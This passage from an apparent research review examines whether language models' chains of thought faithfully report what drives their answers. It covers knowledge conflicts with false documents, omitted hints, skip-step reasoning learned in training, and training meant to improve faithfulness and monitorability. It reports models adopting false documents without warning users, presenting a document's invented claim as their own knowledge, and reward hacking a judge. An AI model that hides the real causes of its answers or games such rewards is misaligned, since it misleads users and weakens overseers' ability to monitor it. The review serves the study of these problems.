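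Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. The similarity between its reasoning in the two conditions was 0.132 lower when its answers were opposite than when they matched, although this result is based on only 12 pairs. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o stated specific facts in the conversation, such as a person's birthplace in Norway, but said it didn't know in the own-knowledge condition. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4o was more faithful than the other models. The conversation already contained an earlier answer that it could repeat, and if it did know the birthplace, its later claim not to know was inaccurate.

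### A weak signal in stated confidence

On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they had answered correctly without a document, a difference that their arguments did not show. The correlation was 0.134, so knowing the fact accounts for only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Among these questions, confidence was unrelated to the subject's popularity.

Models also followed the document more often when they stated lower confidence. In a regression on the obscure questions, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of following the document by about 0.62. Jeripity Venkata recommends that monitors watch stated confidence instead of the argument. The evidence supports using it as little more than an extra clue. The models rated their confidence after writing their reasoning, so the rating may partly reflect the text they had just produced. Gemini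 also gave the top rating in 91% of its responses, so its ratings vary too little to help a monitor much.

When Jeripity Venkata combined all the conditions, Claude's confidence ratings seemed unrelated to whether it followed the document. This may be because the combined data include the document-only condition, in which almost every response followed the document and the rating described confidence in the document. On the obscure questions in the conversation and own-knowledge conditions, Claude tended to follow the document less when its confidence was higher (correlation −0.587).

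### Do models tell the user?

Someone who unknowingly gives a model a false document needs a warning more than a full account of the model's reasoning. Luo and colleagues, most of them at Faculty AI, therefore measured how often models disclose that a document conflicts with what they memorised. Of 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, 142 had a wrong option that could plausibly pass for true. The researchers kept the 86 of these that each of their five models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents supporting the wrong option, without being told whether that option was correct.

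In the first experiment, which also used questions from two older benchmarks, the models read a false document, chose an option and justified it in two to four sentences. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each justification, and separately each reasoning trace, explicitly noted a tension between the document's main claim and what the tested model knew. Only about a third of the responses did, although every prompt contained a conflict. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. The models flagged conflicts least often in the psychology documents, which also misled them most.

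Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict much more often in their traces than in their justifications, so a user who saw only the justifications would miss many of these warnings. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned far more conflicts in its justifications than in its traces. A monitor that read only its traces would underestimate how often the model warned the user. Some of these differences may arise if a provider supplied a summary instead of the raw trace.

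All five models were much more likely to keep the memorised answer when they flagged the conflict, but this doesn't show that flagging made them keep it. A model that contradicts the document can hardly justify its answer without mentioning the disagreement, while one that agrees with the document can simply cite it. Flag and Reason, the method that asks about a conclusion's truth in a separate turn, provides some evidence that prompting a model to notice a conflict can help, but that evidence comes from logic problems.

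Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which models adopt the document's false answer. In silent adoption, the more common one, the model follows the document without flagging a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, it flags the conflict but follows the document anyway. They describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict. However, they used only the justifications when comparing flagging with answers, so the cases counted as silent could include some where the model's trace mentioned the conflict.

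### Document style, stakes and plausibility

In the second experiment, the same models did everyday writing tasks. In one, a man with a stab wound to the chest has very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain the fluid around his heart, but the document recommended draining the space around a lung. Luo and colleagues presented this claim as a LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article or a formal paper. The request was either low-stakes (expanding someone's personal study notes) or high-stakes (updating an emergency department's protocol).

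They expected a careful model to flag more conflicts and carry out fewer requests as the stakes rose. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer requests when the stakes were high, and models flagged conflicts about as often at both levels. The problem is that models often let the error pass at both levels. Flagging equally often isn't necessarily a fault, since a student also benefits from learning that a note about emergency treatment is wrong.

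When given false documents, Claude refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, and when it did carry them out, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to flag a conflict. GPT-5.4 usually did the work and had the highest rate of correcting the false claim. In a sample of 74 refusals from all the models, about 60% were over clinical accuracy, and only nine gave no output.

Claude also carried out fewer requests as the document became more formal, perhaps because the longer documents contained more false details to detect. The other models carried out requests about as often as before. All of them separated the document's claims from their own knowledge less clearly when the document was more formal.

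Plausibility made the largest difference. The five models rated each article-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). As the average rating rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. The models therefore warned least often about the errors that users are also least likely to catch. However, the documents rated as already established were also false, so the models may have become less confident in their own answers after reading them. Picking the right letter in at least 80% of trials shows that a model can usually give the correct answer, but not how easily a document can weaken its confidence in that answer.

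### Is silence about an influence unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A network spreads its computation over many components, so any short text must leave most of it out. They argue that a chain without the hint may be incomplete but still accurately report other parts of the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by contrast, treats a hint that changes the answer but is absent from the chain as a sign that the model went from prompt to answer without using the chain.

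Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the hint-driven switches came with chains that did not mention the hint. They then tested these chains in two other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. Making Llama-3.2-3B forget individual steps changed its answer for at least half of the chains they could test. Many of the chains that omitted the hint therefore contained something that mattered to the answer.

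It is uncertain how much weight these tests deserve. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used them to label 3,066 chains of reasoning. Most of the prominent measures of faithfulness performed close to chance against these labels, and the best scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two such measures disagree about a chain, it is therefore not safe to use either one to overrule the other.

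### More attempts and indirect effects

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether the hint would appear if the model had more chances to mention it. If n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, the value reached almost 0.9 in Gemma-3-4B with 16 samples, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. It barely rose in any of the three models when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking the answer.

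They take the rise as a sign that the chains that didn't mention the hint were otherwise honest but incomplete. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89). Most chains would still omit it, and a user normally sees only one. The flat curves for the other hints also fit this explanation, since a probability near zero would produce a flat curve.

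Their better evidence comes from exchanging chains between prompts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original prompt and c its chain, and x_h and c_h the prompt with the hint and the chain that followed it. The effects are averages over many questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the new chain influences the answer when the hint itself is removed. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The chains therefore helped determine the answer, even though they did not mention the professor.

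As Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found, a chain of thought can influence the answer without mentioning the hint that shaped it. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete. Barez and colleagues require a chain to name the causes that mattered, so by their standard it is unfaithful. Both sides can accept the same facts, and under either label the missing cause is a serious gap for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

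### Omissions and false accounts in knowledge conflicts

The objection rebuts much of the argument based on opposite answers. In the reasoning chains about Tsutomu Seki, Claude recited accurate facts and acknowledged the disagreement, so the chains' similarity is not evidence that it misreported anything. The chains may be incomplete, because they do not show how strongly the instructions influenced the choice.

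It also applies to some silent adoption. If a model took its answer from the document and cited the document, its account may be faithful even though it never mentioned a conflicting memory, because that memory may not have influenced the answer. The user still needed to know that the document was wrong, but omitting this doesn't by itself make the account unfaithful. The one-third flagging rate therefore doesn't measure how often models reason faithfully.

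Brevity is a less convincing explanation when a model's trace mentions the conflict but its justification omits it. A limit of two to four sentences restricts what the justification can include, but a warning about the conflict takes only one sentence. The difficulty of translating a complex computation into text doesn't explain the omission either, because the conflict was already described in the trace.

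A chain of thought that gives a false source for the answer is inaccurate, not just incomplete. Jeripity Venkata examined 2,263 responses that had followed the document, searching for chains that presented the document's claim as the model's own knowledge. The search flagged 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses and between 3.6% and 6.2% of each other model's. About 40% of the flags were false alarms, so the true rates are probably lower. In one genuine case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists. A reader would take Llama's statement as independent support for the document, but the claim came only from the document.

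## Training experiments: how models learn to skip steps, and whether training can prevent it

Researchers can seldom trace a commercial model's false or incomplete written reasoning back to its training, because they do not control the training data. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) instead trained very small transformers from scratch on one kind of arithmetic problem. They varied how reliable the written steps in the training data were to find when the models stopped using such steps.

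### One question, one step, one answer

Each training example contained a question, one written step and an answer:

a × b − c → d − c → o

Here a, b and c are random whole numbers from 0 to 96, and d is the product of a and b. About half the examples have a plus sign instead of the minus. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. In one example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19 and then 96, because −1 and 96 differ by 97.

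Wang and colleagues then corrupted some of the two million examples. With probability ε₁, they replaced a or b in the question with a random number (prompt noise). With probability ε₂, they replaced d in the written step (reasoning noise). They never changed the answer o, so it stayed correct for the original problem. If ε₁ is 1% and ε₂ is 10%, a model that works from the written step will be right about 90% of the time, and one that works from the question will be right about 99% of the time.

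Let f(Q) be the result of working out the whole question Q, and g(C) the result of working out the written step C. Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways of producing the answer A:

stepwise reasoning: A = g(C), whatever the question says

skip-step reasoning: A = f(Q), whatever the step says

A perfect stepwise model and a perfect skip-step model give the same answer on an uncorrupted example. Their answers differ if someone replaces 18 with 30, so that the step reads 30 − 19. The stepwise model then answers 11, while the skip-step model still answers 96.

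A model counts as perfectly faithful only if it reasons step by step and writes the correct step. Reasoning step by step would be enough under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

### The noise threshold

Wang and colleagues trained models at four levels of prompt noise, from 1% to 50%, and many levels of reasoning noise, from 0.1% to 90%. They then measured how often the answer stayed the same when they replaced d with a random number, and how often a model gave the right answer after writing a wrong step. Both rates were close to zero at low levels of reasoning noise and rose steeply once it passed a critical level. Models relied on the written step below that level, but increasingly ignored it and computed the answer from the question as the noise rose further.

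The critical level was higher than the prompt noise, so models kept using the step even when it was slightly less reliable than the question. They also used it when the data had no noise, although working from the question would have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favour the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Here the simpler rule is d − c, which takes one operation instead of the two needed for a × b − c.

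Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the question became (a + b) × c − d, which is harder to work out in one go, and models began to skip the step only at a higher level of reasoning noise. In the other, Wang and colleagues swapped the question and the step, so each example began with the simple expression and the model had to write the complicated one. The answer still depended on the simple expression, so the model was now ignoring the written step.

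Simplicity bias therefore favours faithful reasoning only when the written step makes the answer easier to find. If a large model has memorised an answer, recalling it may be easier than working through a chain of reasoning, and the same bias could lead the model to skip its own steps. Wang and colleagues could not test this because their models had no facts to memorise. Yamin and colleagues used small models that did have facts to memorise, and after fine-tuning these models also learned a simple rule, which was to repeat the end of the premise.

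### Phases of training

A model trained with 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise first learned where the numbers and symbols go, then used three ways of answering in turn.

| Phase | What the answer depends on | Answer if 18 becomes 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The written step | 11 | About 90% |
| Mixed | Whether the question and the step agree | Close to a random guess | About 90% |
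| Skip-step | The question | 96 | About 99% |

The model reasoned faithfully early in training and stopped when ignoring the step became more accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that long fine-tuning on written reasoning could reduce faithfulness in the same way. However, when the question was the less reliable source (10% prompt noise and 1% reasoning noise), the model still reasoned stepwise at the end of training. Models trained on different random samples of the same kind of data changed phase at different times and sometimes finished in different phases.

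In the mixed phase, the model's internal activity differed sharply depending on whether the question and the step agreed. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. The term overstates what happens, because a reader of the chain would see no sign of a check. The model's vocabulary had only numbers and a few symbols, so it could not write that something was wrong. Random guessing is also a poor response to a mismatch. When both kinds of noise were 10%, the best prediction would have given nearly half the probability to each of the two candidate answers, but the model stayed in the mixed phase until training ended.

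### Shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also built an arithmetic counterpart to hints in a prompt. They used problems of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38, and treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of c because they make the answer easier to guess. On problems with these values, changing the intermediate result d altered the answer less often than on the full set, and wrong steps led to right answers more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful.

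The arithmetic alone could produce both results. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so a model that uses the step perfectly will give the same answer after d changes. Averaged over the three shortcut values, such a model would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% across all problems. A fair test would count only changes to d that imply a different answer.

### What a three-layer model can show

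These models had three layers and trained in under an hour on one graphics processor. They show that skip-step reasoning can arise from ordinary next-token prediction, without any reward for looking convincing, whenever the written steps predict the answer less reliably than the question does. The researchers knew exactly how reliable the steps and the question were. The same phases appeared with other moduli and in a five-layer model, although on the original task the larger model moved to skip-step reasoning so quickly that the mixed phase was hard to see.

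The noise thresholds do not show how much error a commercial model would tolerate in its training data. A real chain has many steps, and only some of them may make the answer easier to find. The experiment also tested competition between the question and the chain, rather than between a document and memory. It did not include reinforcement learning, which reasoning models depend on.

### Rewarding only right answers

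A reward for right answers could make chains matter more, if the model needs them to succeed, or less, if it finds another way. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both possibilities by training Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems and matrix puzzles. They cut each chain after every token and recorded how probable the final answer was at that point:

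importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, p_T is its probability after the whole chain, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p_k and p_T are equal. A chain scores near zero if the answer was as likely at the start as at the end.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The chains also became less informative on 17 tasks. A chain counted as informative if GPT-4o-mini could find the same answer from the chain alone as from the chain and question together.

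Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same tasks without a chain. On tasks where the chains had ended up both unimportant and uninformative, this worked about as well, with accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with a chain raised accuracy by 18 points compared with training without one. As in the arithmetic experiment, the models used their written steps only when these helped. Rewarding only right answers thus makes chains matter less on some tasks, but the results do not support a general decline.

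Such rewards can also teach a model to rely on something its written reasoning leaves out. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Gemma3-1B learned arithmetic from questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under an ordinary reward for right answers, the model followed wrong guesses increasingly often during training but seldom mentioned them.

Developers often train models to keep their reasoning chains short, since long ones are expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that such training mostly lowered faithfulness in three open models. This was mainly because final outputs became less consistent, not because the chains lost information. The chains remained almost as useful to monitors.

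### Training a model to report what influenced it

The remedies described earlier mostly change the prompt, as QUIRE does when it returns missing statements to the model. Training changes the model itself, which creates a different risk. A model rewarded for its chain may learn to write text that scores well while producing its answers exactly as before. Changing only the text can still make the chain more faithful, for example if a hint determines the answer and the chain starts to report that. The training fails if the new text scores well but doesn't describe what caused the answer.

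Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tied the reward to what the model actually does:

1. Ask the model a question with a cue, such as a user's opinion, and again without it.
2. Show a second model the first question, the chain and the answer, and have it predict the answer given without the cue.
3. Treat the chain as faithful if the prediction is right.
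4. Have the original model rewrite its unfaithful chains, and keep the rewrites that lead to a right prediction.
5. Train the model towards the faithful chains and away from the others.

A chain of thought gets no reward for attributing the answer to the cue when the cue made no difference, because the prediction will then be wrong. Hase and Potts scored the results by the square root of recall × specificity. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. Training raised this score for GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87% with fewer than 3% false alarms. Training worked much better than instructing models to be faithful, but it usually reduced accuracy by 1–2 points.

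In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model wrote that eating it was probably not unacceptable and answered "no". After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered "no". The cue influences the answer as much as before, but the model now acknowledges that influence in its written reasoning.

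The low rate of false alarms is evidence that the model did not just learn a stock confession. The improvement also carried over to cues the model had not seen in training, but hardly to cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, the score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. The model may have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than influence in general, but language models also have trouble with negation, which could explain the difference.

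Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions without cues, for instance by asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. Predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning chains. A natural next test, which they did not try, would be a knowledge conflict with a false document as the cue and the memorised answer as the one to predict.

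*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards the wording more directly. A response earns the highest reward if its answer shows the intended effect of a change to the prompt and its chain of thought names that change as the reason. A model could earn this reward by naming the change every time, even when it would have given the same answer without the change.

### Rewarding agreement with retrieved documents

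Training can also target how a model uses documents. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied models that alternate between thinking, searching Wikipedia and reading the results before they answer. Search-R1, whose developers had rewarded it only for right answers, used the retrieved text properly in just 56.4% of its reasoning passages on HotpotQA, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhou and colleagues trained a new version with two small additions to the reward R:

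R = correct answer + 0.05 × (reasoning agrees with the documents) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the reasoning)

Using only the first addition gave the best results. Across seven sets of questions, average agreement with the documents rose from 60.8% to 69.7% and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%.

The gain in agreement is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the same model judged agreement both during training and in the results. This judge had matched a human's labels on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from the ordinary Search-R1, and a model trained against a judge can learn to write text that the judge wrongly scores highly. Accuracy depends only on the answer key, so the judge's mistakes could not have inflated it.

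The timing of the new reward also mattered. In the main results, it was added only after a first round of training that rewarded correct answers alone. When Zhou and colleagues applied it from the start, agreement reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing the task better. The evidence for that is weak, since accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's. The model may have used the documents more closely without this improving its answers.

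Reasoning that agrees with the documents isn't necessarily faithful, because training would also reward an accurate summary followed by a memorised answer. Altering the passages would show whether the answers follow them.

### Making answers depend on the chain

A few good examples might help a model that bypasses its chain of thought because it can't write useful steps. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the chain had ended up with almost no importance. They fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini before the usual reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the chain's final importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to 50% or more with the larger sets.

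Adding importance or informativeness to the reward also raised both, without examples and with little change in accuracy. A model could game the informativeness reward by copying the question into the chain, so Yu and colleagues removed restatements of the question and scored the chains again. The gain remained. This check does not cover a weakness in the importance reward, which favours chains that leave the answer open until late. A model could write such a chain without naming the reasons for its choice.

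The experiments in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. In the most successful method, only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to the changes in the weights. The model trained on the professor's guesses then mentioned them far more often. To find out whether the mentions mattered, the researchers altered the guess either in the chain or in the prompt and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers:

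balance = (shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

Under ordinary training, the balance became increasingly negative, meaning that the answer depended more on the prompt than on the chain. With the new method, it stayed near or above zero. This is the most direct evidence that training can change what produces the answer as well as what the chain mentions, but it comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new method on ordinary mathematics followed wrong hints about as often as one with standard training. However, its chains kept showing the hinted value, while those of the model with standard training showed it less and less.

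Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain when the output that follows it is more probable after that chain than after other chains written for the same prompt. No judge reads the text, so the training does not reward the model for writing what a judge would like. They say the method can work by revelation, where the model behaves as before but its chain now shows why, or by replacement, where both the chain and the behaviour change. In tests on models whose chains had become less useful to monitors, they found signs of both.

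The evidence that the chains came to influence answers more is weaker. On ethical questions, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. The chains also nearly doubled in length, so a smaller proportion of the text had any effect.

### Does improving one measure improve the others?

Sun and colleagues compared contextual measures of faithfulness, which alter the text of the reasoning chain, with the parametric measure, which makes the model forget a step. If the measures all captured the same property, training on one should raise scores on the others. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains and scored them with one measure, then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters towards the highest-scoring chains. Some of the training also pushed the models away from the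 lowest-scoring chains.

Training on a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric measure raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric measure is the more reliable target. The success rates hardly support this, because they are similar in both directions (83% and 85%). The size of the gains is better evidence. Training on a contextual measure produced between about a fifth and more than four-fifths of the parametric gain from direct training, depending on the measure.

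Training for one contextual measure sometimes worsened scores on another. Models trained to respond to added mistakes scored worse on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. A good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same when the chain is reworded, so these models may have become more sensitive to any change in the text, whether or not it altered the meaning.

After training, accuracy rose by 6–8 points on the science questions and barely changed on the logic ones. Faithfulness scores rose only slightly, by an average of 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1. Many of these gains came from reasoning chains that fitted their answers better. For a question about how to improve one's health, Qwen2.5-7B originally chose a spa trip, although its written reasoning was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training,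 it chose the same option with the reasoning that rest is good for health.

The second argument is easier to follow, but it could also be a better justification for a choice the model would have made anyway. All these scores are proxies, so the experiment can show which of them rise together, but not whether the chains came to describe more accurately how the models chose.
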